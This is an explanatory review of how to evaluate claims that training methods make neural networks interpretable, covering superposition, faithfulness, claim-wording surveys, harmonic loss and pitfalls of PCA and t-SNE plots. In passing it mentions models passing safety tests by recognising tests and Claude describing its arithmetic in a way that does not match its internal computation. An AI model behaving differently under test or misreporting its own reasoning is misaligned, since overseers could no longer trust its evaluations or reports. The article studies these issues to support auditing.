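# Evidence for claims that a training method makes neural networks more interpretable

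## What it means to train a model to be interpretable

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output from its input. Engineers choose a network's architecture, its training data and its loss (the number that training reduces), but they do not write the procedure that the finished network follows. Training finds that procedure and encodes it in millions or billions of unlabelled numbers. Most interpretability researchers try to work out the procedure from the finished network. A smaller group changes the training itself, hoping to produce a network that is easier to understand.

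Safety researchers want interpretable networks partly because behavioural tests leave gaps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a model may pass a safety test simply because it has learned to recognise tests. An auditor who could read the network itself would rely less on how it behaves when tested. Experiments can examine whether a given training method makes this more feasible, but only once "interpretable" has a definite meaning.

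### Five features in two units

A small example introduces the basic vocabulary. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five inputs into two hidden units and then recover all five. We can let the inputs stand for five properties of a short piece of text: it contains a double quote, a single quote, an open bracket, a French word or a date.

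The weights are the numbers on the connections. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The activations are the values that the two hidden units take for a particular input. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, and on the usual account each feature corresponds to a direction. For example, a French word moves the pair of activations in one direction across the plane, and a date moves it in another. This definition is imprecise, and Elhage and colleagues considered three versions without firmly committing to any of them.

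Two units offer only two directions at right angles. When many of the inputs were active at once, the network gave the two most important features a direction each and dropped the other three. When each input was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a double quote at full strength also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on the detectors for the two features beside it. The output stage can remove this weak signal by subtracting a threshold and setting anything negative to zero, which causes little error as long as two features seldom occur together.

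This packing of more features than dimensions is called superposition. If the feature directions are the columns of a matrix W, the representation is in superposition exactly when WᵀW has no inverse. This is always the case when W has five columns of two entries each. Large networks would have far more room for superposition, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

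In the pentagon, each unit responds to several features. If the direction for the double quote lies along the first unit, that unit also activates, about a third as strongly, for a single quote or a date. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Superposition is the standard explanation for polysemantic units in large language models, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis there, and they cite work in which units became polysemantic even though there were enough for each feature to have its own. A training method that reduces superposition may therefore still leave polysemantic units.

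One tool for reading a network like this is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the network's activations without changing the network. A probe on the two hidden units could pick out French text fairly well. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) likens probes to thermometers and adds that finding information in a layer does not explain whether or how the network uses it. Another tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can rebuild the original values. For the pentagon, the ideal list has five entries, one per property.

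Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, or with its average, to see what changes. Zeroing the first unit would erase the double quote and leave the single quote and the open bracket pushing the remaining unit in the same direction, differing only in strength. A circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out one task. Researchers test a proposed circuit by checking that the behaviour fails when they ablate the circuit and persists when they ablate everything else. In practice, small circuits seldom pass both tests, and Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

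### Changing a model and reading one

Probes and sparse autoencoders turn a model's internals into something a person can inspect, without changing what the model computes. Ablation changes the computation in a single run but leaves the weights as they were. A training method produces a different model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) classifies a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that altering them alters the output. It also includes hybrids, in which some information bypasses the readable part through a side channel. Hybrids keep more of the model's performance, but what people can read corresponds less closely to what the model does.

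The main families of training methods are these:

- New losses change what training rewards; harmonic loss, for example, scores each possible answer by its distance from a learned centre.
- Sparse weights force most connections to zero, so that each unit has only a few inputs to trace.
- Special activation functions aim at cleaner neurons, usually by making the units in a layer compete.
- Concept bottlenecks send some or all of the prediction through a layer whose units stand for concepts that people have named.
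- Localised training confines a capability to a chosen part of the network, where developers can find it and, if necessary, remove it.

The softmax linear unit, an early attempt at the competing-units idea, multiplies each unit's value by its share in a softmax over the layer, so that one strongly active unit suppresses the others. More neurons came to match a single recognisable concept. But according to Barez and colleagues, the suppressed units remained polysemantic at low values, and a later normalisation step could scale those values up again. Anyone who inspected only the strongest units would have seen an improvement and missed the part of the polysemanticity that had moved to the weak ones.

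The label "inherently interpretable" is therefore not evidence that a model is interpretable. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the claim should be held to the same tests as explanations of ordinary models. They give a cautionary example in attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the other words in a text. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation of the model's decisions, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

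### What the claim has to specify

In full, the claim for a training method is that model A, trained with the method, is easier to understand than baseline model B for a given reading tool, reader and question, with a stated reduction in capability. Model B is trained without the method and matched to A on size, data or loss. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) includes most of these elements. It compares sparse and dense models of similar loss by applying the same pruning procedure to both on 20 hand-made tasks.

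Leaving any of these terms unstated can lead to errors, as the two-unit network shows. Suppose a team invents a new loss and presents two models. In model A, trained with the loss, each hidden unit responds to exactly one property of the text. Model B, trained without the loss, has the pentagon. The team concludes that the loss makes networks interpretable.

The difference may come from the training data rather than the loss function. In the original experiments, how often the inputs were active determined whether the model learned a pentagon or two clean directions. If the team had trained A on text in which the five properties turn up more often, it would have got clean units with the old loss function as well. Model A is also tidier partly because it has stopped representing three of the five properties. Unless a comparison also measures capability, this will look like a gain in clarity.

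The choice of tool can also decide the result. The team looked at units one by one, which favours A. A good sparse autoencoder applied to B would recover five clean features against A's two, reversing the ranking. Using the same tool on every model partly addresses this problem. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies one procedure for explaining single weights to sparse models and to dense controls, and finds that the procedure can explain a large fraction of the weights in the sparse models but not in the dense ones. The comparison is fair for this tool, but a tool that works on directions instead of single weights might narrow the gap.

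Interpretability also depends on the reader. Someone who knows about the pentagon can plot B's two activations and read off the property, while a newcomer sees two meaningless numbers. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, 2026) therefore defines interpretability for a "target entity" and not as a property of the model alone. Readers' reactions can also create an apparent benefit. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words that played no part in its decisions. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and do better at their task.

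The comparison also depends on which feature is tested. Model A gives the cleaner reading of whether the text contains a double quote, but it gives no reading of whether the text contains French, because it never stored that feature. A team that picks its questions after looking at its models can make almost any method look good. Barez and colleagues list this among the field's bad practices, saying that papers report carefully selected examples, often without the failures or any figure for how much of the model the examples cover.

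Researchers disagree about how much capability a model must lose to be interpretable. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that models built for transparency, particularly those with concept bottlenecks or sparse weights, typically fall short of ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. Barbiero calls the trade-off an artefact of design and reports interpretable language models that match their opaque equivalents. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that interpretability improves with scale and that the model Steerling-8B is competitive with open models that used 2 to 16 times more compute. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different comparisons. Other developers' models differ in data and tuning as well as training method, so the clearest way to measure the loss is to compare a model with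 one that differs only in training method.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can persuade its reader and still be wrong about the model. Papers often conflate two qualities that Jacovi and Goldberg separate: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives an example of an explanation that has the first quality but not the second. The language model Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. When researchers asked how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. They traced its internal computation and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other computing its last digit. The schoolbook account is correct arithmetic and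 matches how most readers would do the sum, so they would accept it. The tracing is also an explanation that needs checking. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and may add artefacts of its own.

A training method can make a model's explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. If developers train a model to imitate explanations that people wrote, its explanations will sound right, but the training does not require them to reflect the computation that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They think this may be worse than any other combination of plausibility and faithfulness, because the judge will act on the explanation.

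They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness at all, because people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The alternative is to test what the explanation implies. If it marks certain words as decisive, deleting them should change the output, and deleting the others should not. Such tests are proxies that rest on assumptions. Erasing words, for instance, makes most sense if each word contributes independently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the verdicts can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg would replace the yes-or-no verdict with degrees of faithfulness, so that researchers could call a method faithful enough for one task or one kind of input.

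### Five senses of "interpretable"

Even when the model, tool, reader and question are fixed, studies differ in what they count as understanding. Some mean that the model is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover a property from its activations. The pentagon passes that test even though its units are muddled. Others mean that the model is simulatable, meaning that someone given an explanation can predict its output on a new input. A model that gives the same answer to every input is fully simulatable, whatever happens inside it.

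In a third group of studies, researchers look for small mechanisms, with few components and connections per task. Small mechanisms take less work to inspect, but a circuit of four connections can still compute something that nobody knows how to describe. Editing is more demanding than inspection because changing a component must change the intended behaviour and nothing else. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers can locate a mechanism, confirm its causal role and still be unable to control the behaviour reliably.

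A model is auditable if investigators who do not know what is wrong with it can find out. This sense of interpretability is the closest to a safety auditor's work, and a model can be interpretable in the other senses without being auditable. People may be able to decode, predict and edit every concept in a concept bottleneck and still miss a hidden behaviour, because the designers chose the concepts before anyone knew what would go wrong. Published evaluations mostly measure properties further removed from auditing. Gao, Meng and colleagues found no widely accepted definition or metric for intrinsic interpretability, and found that the literature relies mainly on sparsity, modularity and disentanglement. A feature in a sparse model can still respond to several unrelated things.

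## What published papers offer as evidence

Several research groups have gone through large numbers of interpretability papers and counted what evidence they contain. In the most recent count, *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) took 186 claims about the internals of models from 50 papers and compared how strongly each was worded with how strong the method behind it was. About half of the claims were worded more strongly than their methods supported.

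### A ladder of evidence

They compared the two using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts questions about cause and effect into three rungs. Evidence from one rung cannot by itself answer a question on a higher one. Their running example is refusal, where a language model turns down a harmful request.

The weakest evidence is association. Researchers collect prompts, note whether the model refuses each one, and train a probe to predict refusal from the activations h at some layer. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about refusal, so p(refusal | h) ≠ p(refusal). This shows that refusal can be decoded at that layer, but not that the layer helps produce it, because an earlier layer may hold some other property of the prompt that drives both the activations and the refusal.

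The middle rung is intervention. Researchers overwrite the activations with a chosen value h′, let the rest of the network run as usual, and measure how often the model refuses, written p(refusal | do(h := h′)). If this rate differs from the ordinary refusal rate, changing this layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, at least on the prompts they tried. Other layers might have the same effect, and the result might not hold for a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the model's refusals).

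The top rung is counterfactual and concerns a single case. For example, after a jailbreak has made a model comply with a harmful request, a researcher might ask which change to the activations would have made it refuse. Joshi and colleagues argue that an answer requires a causal model specifying what stays fixed when the activations change. They also put claims of necessity and uniqueness on this rung, such as the claim that no other component could have produced the behaviour.

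The annotation placed each method on the ladder according to what it can establish, and each claim according to its wording:

| Rung | Question | Methods | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Does A go together with B? | Probes, attention maps, lists of inputs that activate a sparse autoencoder's feature | "correlates with", "is decodable" |
| 2. Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Ablation, activation patching, steering | "causally affects", "mediates" |
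| 3. Counterfactual | In this case, would changing A have changed B? | Causal scrubbing, necessity tests, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another, and steering adds a chosen direction to the activations during a run. Causal scrubbing tests whether a proposed mechanism accounts for the whole behaviour. The gap is the claim's rung minus the method's rung, with a negative difference counted as zero. For example, a team that trains a probe and writes that the model "encodes" refusal has a gap of two, while a team that ablates some components and calls them "the refusal circuit" has a gap of one.

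### Claims worded above their evidence

Joshi and colleagues could score 185 of the claims. They found no gap between wording and method in 86, a gap of one rung in 76 and a gap of two rungs in 23. This means 53.5% of the claims were worded more strongly than the method supported, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. The rate was similar for claims in abstracts (53.3%) and claims elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts does not explain it. The average rate was highest in papers that search for circuits (64%) and lowest in applied papers (35%).

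The figure depends heavily on how one interprets a few common words. Of the 186 claims, 36 had associational evidence, 150 had interventional evidence, and none had counterfactual evidence, so any claim that a model "encodes" or "computes" something automatically counted as a gap. Yet many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can decode the property, and the checklist at the end of the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. "The circuit" may likewise mean only the circuit that the researchers happened to find. When the team excluded 12 gaps that depended only on such conventions, the share fell to 47.0%.

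The upper two rungs are also harder to separate for neural networks than for medicine. A doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient, but a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a changed activation. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open research question when patching gives the same answer as a true counterfactual. Most of the one-rung gaps lie between these two rungs, so they depend on where the line is drawn. The two-rung gaps do not, but they do depend on how "encodes" is read.

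Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers, extracted the claims and assigned the rungs, following written rules. People defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples and arranged checks of 43 claims from 12 papers against the originals; 84% of these claims needed no correction. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same 186 claims from a fixed prompt. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large; Opus 4.5 found a gap in 41.9% this time. Agreement on the claims' rungs was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, below the threshold of 0.6 that the team had set in advance. The confidence interval of 44% to 63% covers only the variation between papers, so the real uncertainty is wider.

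Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They measured what a hurried reader might take from a sentence, and they attribute the gaps largely to the field's lack of agreed terms. They did not lower a claim's rung for a hedge such as "may encode", though the annotators noted an explicit hedge in only 3 of the 99 claims with a gap. One of the papers described "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm that a network had learned. This wording went one or two rungs beyond the paper's methods, but several other groups have since replicated the findings. Joshi and colleagues' analysis of wording shows that the verb in an abstract is a poor guide to the experiment behind it, but not how often a claim is true despite too little evidence in the paper.

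### Examples, metrics and user tests

In an older review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues examined whether papers on explainable AI evaluate their explanations at all. Explainable AI is a broad field whose methods mostly explain single predictions. They searched twelve leading conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers with words such as "explain" or "interpret" in the title, and found 312 that introduced a method.

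Of these papers, 33% contained only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look reasonable and that the researchers may have picked for that reason. Quantitative evaluations appeared in 58% of the papers and user studies in 22%. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, so about one paper in twenty included a test with specialists in a real application. Papers relied less on anecdotes over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

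A quantitative evaluation may still measure the wrong thing. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness (their term for faithfulness) and coherence (their term for plausibility). Of the 181 papers with quantitative evaluations, 73 measured only one property, often coherence. They illustrate the problem with a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow is faithful to this classifier. A test that compares the highlighted area with the animal's outline would give that explanation a low score and give a high score to a false explanation that highlighted the animal.

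In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure for tests with people, 0.7% of the 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI that they found in the Scopus database with a librarian's help. Only 253 of those papers had terms in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people. The team reviewed these by hand, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 described some form of human test.

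The 0.7% figure almost certainly underestimates how many papers include human tests. The search looked for "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Nauta and colleagues read the main text of each paper and found a rate about thirty times as high, though only among papers that introduced a method at selective conferences. Suh and colleagues reply to such doubts that even a tenfold increase would bring their figure to just 7%.

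In their closer reading of 237 papers whose abstracts or titles suggested human evaluation, they found that 46% contained none. Some researchers had compared their system's output with labels that people had written earlier, and others argued that a model explainable by design needs no human test. Among the papers that did include human evaluation, thirteen gave no number of participants, and some teams recruited only two or three experts. Many teams only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors.

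Some claims don't need a test with people. Suh and colleagues accept that broad human evaluation is probably unnecessary when researchers use explanations to make scientific discoveries, because experts can check the discovery itself. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that human ratings cannot establish faithfulness. The shortage of user studies therefore weakens claims that people understand a model better, but it matters less for claims that a circuit is smaller or that an intervention works.

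### Scores for four families of methods

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, graded methods instead of counting papers. They think that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models if it met three scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could in principle prove it wrong. A method is reproducible if it finds the same mechanism on repeated runs and after small disturbances. A claim is predictive if researchers can use it to work out in advance how the model will behave under new conditions. None of the four families they graded meets all three standards:

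| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Lee and colleagues assigned these grades by their own judgement and describe no scoring procedure or sample of papers. Their discussion supports some grades better than others. They question the reproducibility of sparse autoencoders by citing an experiment in which a refusal feature found in chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text. As evidence for concept bottlenecks, they cite a knee X-ray grading system that performed better when experts corrected it, but they add that such concepts transfer poorly to other tasks. They hardly discuss probes, which received the only "Yes" for reproducibility.

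Grades for whole families also hide differences between experiments. For example, a probe result becomes easier to refute if researchers predict what will happen when they alter the direction the probe found, and then alter it. Probes do at least as well as any other family in the table but are on the bottom rung of the causal ladder, because the table and the ladder measure different qualities.

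### Training methods in these counts

Only Nauta and colleagues report how many of the papers they reviewed changed the model and how many explained a finished one. Of the 312 papers, 50% introduced tools for explaining trained models, 49% built interpretability into the model, and 6% trained a model to reproduce explanations supplied with the data. Some papers belong to more than one group. The built-in group includes sparsity constraints during training, but also attention mechanisms and models simple enough to read directly, so fewer than 49% may concern training methods. Nauta and colleagues do not break down their evaluation figures by group, but they note that some researchers skipped quantitative evaluation because they considered their architecture inherently interpretable. Most of the papers deal with classifiers, and none is later than 2020, so the percentages are a weak guide to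 recent work on sparse language models.

Joshi and colleagues studied 50 papers: 16 on circuit discovery, 7 on applications, 5 on evaluation, 3 on where models store knowledge, and 19 others. They have no category for training methods and have not published the list of papers, so readers cannot count the ones on training methods. Suh and colleagues do not separate training methods from tools either. In the table by Lee and colleagues, concept bottlenecks are the only family that clearly requires a change in training.

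Claims about training methods also compare models, and the ladder, as the annotators used it, does not capture that comparison. Suppose a team trains two models that differ only in their loss, repeats this from several random starting points, and finds that a probe for refusal is consistently more accurate on the models with the new loss. Each probe result is only an association, but changing the loss is an intervention, so the team has good evidence that the new loss makes refusal more decodable. Another team might ablate a circuit in its new model without training a baseline. It would have interventional evidence about that model, but no evidence that the training method made the circuit easier to find. None of the four publications reports how often researchers include a matched baseline, so their figures don't show how many claimed improvements are due to the training.

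## Low-dimensional plots and explained variance

Much of the evidence that a training method makes neural networks more interpretable comes from plots. Researchers train one model with the method and one without, plot each model's internal representations as points on a page, and show that the method's points form a neater pattern. The representations may have 16 to several thousand dimensions, so the plotting procedure has to discard most of them. Whether the pattern reflects the model depends on what the procedure keeps.

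### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. It subtracts the average from every point, then picks the direction with the greatest variance as the first principal component. It picks each later component as the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to all earlier ones, until no variance remains. A PCA plot usually shows each point's position along the first two components.

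The variances along the components add up to the total variance of the cloud, and a component's share of this total is its explained variance. If the variances are 6, 3 and 1, the first two components explain 90% of the total, and a plot of those two leaves out 10%. If the points lie on a flat sheet inside a 16-dimensional space, the first two components explain 100%.

A plot with high explained variance shows most of the variation in the activations, but that variation may not affect the network's output. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. The first direction explains 99% of the variance (100/101). If the next layer uses only the second direction, a one-dimensional plot of the first omits everything that determines that layer's output.

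### Circles and lattices from a new loss

*Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (Baek, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses PCA plots as its main evidence for replacing the usual loss function, cross-entropy. An ordinary classifier ends with one weight vector wᵢ for each possible answer. It gives each answer a score, yᵢ = wᵢ · x, where x is the representation, and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax, pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ). The cross-entropy loss is −log p for the correct answer. This loss approaches zero only as the gap between the correct score and the others grows without limit, so training can keep enlarging the weights.

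Harmonic loss keeps the −log p but computes the probabilities from distances:

dᵢ = ‖wᵢ − x‖,  pᵢ = (1/dᵢⁿ) / Σⱼ (1/dⱼⁿ)

The exponent n controls how sharply the probability falls with distance. With n = 1 and distances of 1, 2 and 4, the three answers get probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14%. Doubling every distance leaves these unchanged, so scaling everything up does not reduce the loss. The loss is lowest when x equals the correct weight vector, so that vector tends to become the centre of its class.

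Baek and colleagues tested the loss on five small tasks with a known mathematical structure. On each task, they trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain stack of fully connected layers) and a small transformer with each loss, from 20 random starting points. Every number, grid point or family member in a task had its own embedding, a learned vector of 16 numbers. They plotted the first two principal components of these embeddings.

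| Task | What the network predicts | Embeddings with cross-entropy | Embeddings with harmonic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | The fourth corner of a parallelogram on a 5 × 5 grid | Imperfect grids, or variance left in other dimensions | The grid, in almost every run |
| Modular addition | x + y, starting again from 0 at 31 | Often no circle in the MLP | A circle in almost every MLP run |
| Equivalence classes | Whether x and y leave the same remainder after division by 5 | Correct groups, often stretched | Tighter groups |
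| Genealogy | A parent, grandparent or sibling in a tree of 127 nodes | No clear tree | A tree, in the MLP only |
| Permutations | The result of two successive reorderings of four items | Less distinct clusters | Generally better-separated clusters in the MLP |

The paper's most striking result, that two components explain 100% of the variance, comes only from the lattice task. The benefits were also less consistent in transformers. On modular addition, the harmonic transformer produced circles about as often as the standard one, but its first two components generally explained more of the variance.

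These experiments meet several of the requirements for a good comparison. The baseline has the same architecture, data and optimiser settings, the results cover many runs, and the researchers knew in advance what structure a network could use. The harmonic models also needed similar or smaller amounts of training data to generalise, so the tidier embeddings did not come from a weaker model. Baek and colleagues have good evidence that their loss simplifies the geometry of small networks on tasks like these.

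Single-layer networks trained to recognise handwritten digits reached 92.50% accuracy with cross-entropy and 92.49% with harmonic loss. Displayed as images, the harmonic weights look like the digits, and most weights at the edges are almost zero. The cross-entropy weights do not look like digits, but this is not surprising, because each one measures how strongly a pixel counts for or against a digit, whereas a harmonic weight vector is a typical example to which the network compares its input.

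The evidence from language models is weaker. Baek and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-2 small, with 128 million parameters, and examined pairs of related words such as jump/jumped and fasten/fastened. If the past tense corresponds to a consistent direction, two such pairs should form a parallelogram. They projected the words' embeddings onto two principal components and measured how far each set of four was from a parallelogram:

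‖(E_jump − E_jumped) − (E_fasten − E_fastened)‖ / σ

Here σ is the typical length of an embedding across the vocabulary. The harmonic model had lower error on all twelve sets of word pairs, and its validation loss was slightly lower (3.146 against 3.159).

The measure uses two of the embedding's 768 dimensions. Four points can form a parallelogram in those two and be badly misaligned in the other 766, although a parallelogram in the full space always projects to a parallelogram (or a flattened one). The error also shrinks if the words in each pair are close together, whatever direction separates them, because σ does not depend on the size of the parallelogram. The paper's examples are some evidence against this explanation, since the harmonic model's parallelograms tend to be rectangular and the standard model's tend to be flat. The harmonic model was also trained with ten times the peak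 learning rate and half the warm-up period, so the loss function was not the only difference between the models.

### Explained variance as a score

In the original experiments, explained variance supplemented plots whose correct shape was known. In *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026) used it as a general score for interpretability. They replaced the ordinary (Euclidean) distance with alternatives such as cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, and trained image classifiers and language models with each. They counted an image classifier as more interpretable if two components explained more of the variance in its last layer of features, or if it took fewer components to explain 90% of it. For language models, they used the share explained by five components.

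Miller-Golub and colleagues repeated the modular-addition experiment and again found a circle. Two components explained nearly all the variance with harmonic loss but only about 20–30% with cross-entropy, which supports the original result. They call the high figure a "quantitative and visual certificate of representation clarity". That description is reasonable for modular addition because a circle is a natural solution, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to photographs of a hundred kinds of object, which have no such natural two-dimensional arrangement.

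The share of variance that two components explain falls as the number of classes grows, even when the classes are perfectly organised. Suppose a classifier maps every image of a class to a single point and places the K class points at equal distances from one another. The points form a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle, which spans K − 1 dimensions. If the classes are the same size, the variance is equal in all of these dimensions, so two components explain 2/(K − 1) of it. That is 100% for 3 classes, 50% for 5, 22% for 10 and 2% for 100.

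*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) plots an example with ten equally spaced clusters in ten dimensions, each containing 100 points with a little random noise. By the same calculation, a PCA plot of this example shows only about 22% of the variance. Real classes need not be equally spaced, because a network might reasonably put cats nearer to dogs than to lorries. Related classes can also fit into fewer dimensions. A high share of explained variance may therefore reflect meaningful relations between classes, but the network may also have merged classes that it should keep apart.

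The follow-up may include an example of this. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a vision transformer trained with cross-entropy was 40% accurate, and two components explained 10% of the variance in its features. With Euclidean harmonic loss, accuracy fell to 29% and explained variance rose to 84%. Miller-Golub and colleagues describe this as an interpretability advantage. Accuracy does not always fall when explained variance rises. On the same images, a different network, ResNet-50, trained with cosine distance gained about four points of accuracy while its explained variance rose from 11% to 59%.

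Another ResNet-50, trained on ten classes with the Chebyshev distance (the largest difference in any one coordinate), scored 99.95%. A single component was enough to explain 90% of the variance, and the network was still 90.5% accurate. Its classes might lie along a line, or a few unusual images might produce enormous activations while small differences elsewhere separate the classes. Both cases would give the same score, but the network would be much harder to read from a plot in the second.

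The evaluation of language models also measures effective rank, which describes how many dimensions the representations use. It equals exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ is the share of variance in component k. Miller-Golub and colleagues treat a high effective rank as a sign of good performance, because it means that the representations have not collapsed into a few dimensions. If a model with 768 dimensions has all its variance in five equal components, its explained-variance score is 100% and its effective rank is 5. If the variance is equal in all 768 directions, the score falls to 0.65% and the effective rank rises to 768. The evaluation therefore treats concentrated variance as a sign of both interpretability and poor performance, although intermediate models can do moderately well on both measures.

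The statistical support for the new distances is also weak. Miller-Golub and colleagues compared 17 distances with the Euclidean one across 16 combinations of dataset and network, and marked seven as significantly changing the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance. None of the seven remains significant at the 0.05 level after the correction for multiple tests in the same table. Under the table's sign convention, all seven need more components than the Euclidean distance, which contradicts the text. Several of the detailed results agree with the text, so the signs may be reversed.

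High explained variance can even arise from noise, if the data come in a sequence. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a point that takes independent random steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps. Each position contains all the earlier steps, so neighbouring positions are similar and slow drifts account for most of the variance. They proved that over a long walk the k-th component follows a cosine with k half-cycles and has variance proportional to 1/k². Since the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, its share of the total is

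ρₖ = 6 / (π²k²)

In a principal component analysis of a high-dimensional random walk, the first component explains 61% of the variance and the first two together explain 76%. A plot of the walk on these two components is a smooth parabola, even though each step is independent of the others. Researchers who plot a network's weights this way during training should therefore expect a smooth curve and high explained variance even if the weights are moving at random.

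This baseline applies to ordered data such as training paths, not to the embeddings of 31 different numbers, which are not successive positions on a walk. For independent random points with equal variance in all 16 dimensions, two components would explain 12.5% of the variance in a very large sample. With only 31 points, they would explain about 30%, by a standard approximation, because PCA selects the directions that happen to vary most in the sample. The harmonic models' results on the lattice and the circle are far above 30%.

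### What t-SNE discards

PCA shows a flat projection, so clusters that are far apart in the full space can land on top of each other. A method called t-SNE tries instead to keep each point's neighbours close to it on the page. It works in four steps:

1. For each point i, convert its squared distances to the other points into probabilities, so that near neighbours get high values: p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²).
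2. Choose each σᵢ so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity.
3. Average the probabilities for i and j in both directions to give one affinity for each pair.
4. Place the points on the page, compute a second set of affinities proportional to 1/(1 + distance²), and move the points until the two sets match as closely as possible.

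Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that a t-SNE plot cannot show how strongly the data cluster. In their main argument, adding a constant C to every squared distance in the first step multiplies each exponential by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). This factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Since this holds for any σᵢ, the perplexity rule selects the same σᵢ as before. The affinities, and therefore the possible plots, are unchanged.

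t-SNE can show two clear clusters even when all the points are almost equally far apart. For example, two groups of points might have a distance of 1 between points in the same group and 3 between points in different groups. The silhouette score, a standard measure of clustering, is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is a point's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. Here it is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to √101 ≈ 10.05 within groups and √109 ≈ 10.44 between them. The silhouette score drops to about 0.04, but t-SNE can still produce exactly the same plot.

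Bergam and colleagues show that any dataset can be altered in this way to bring its silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero. Points with the new distances always exist, but n points generally need n − 1 dimensions, so no 16-dimensional embedding of 31 numbers could be an exact impostor of this kind. Something similar happens in ordinary high-dimensional data, because independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. When Bergam and colleagues sampled two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became steadily more uniform as the number of dimensions grew, while the t-SNE plots hardly changed.

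This insensitivity can be useful because it filters out noise that would hide the clusters. In the worked example, the groups are still real after the shift, since every point remains closer to its own group than to the other. But a reader cannot judge from the plot how far apart the groups are. If a training method appears to produce more distinct clusters than a baseline under t-SNE, the researchers should calculate the separation in the original space.

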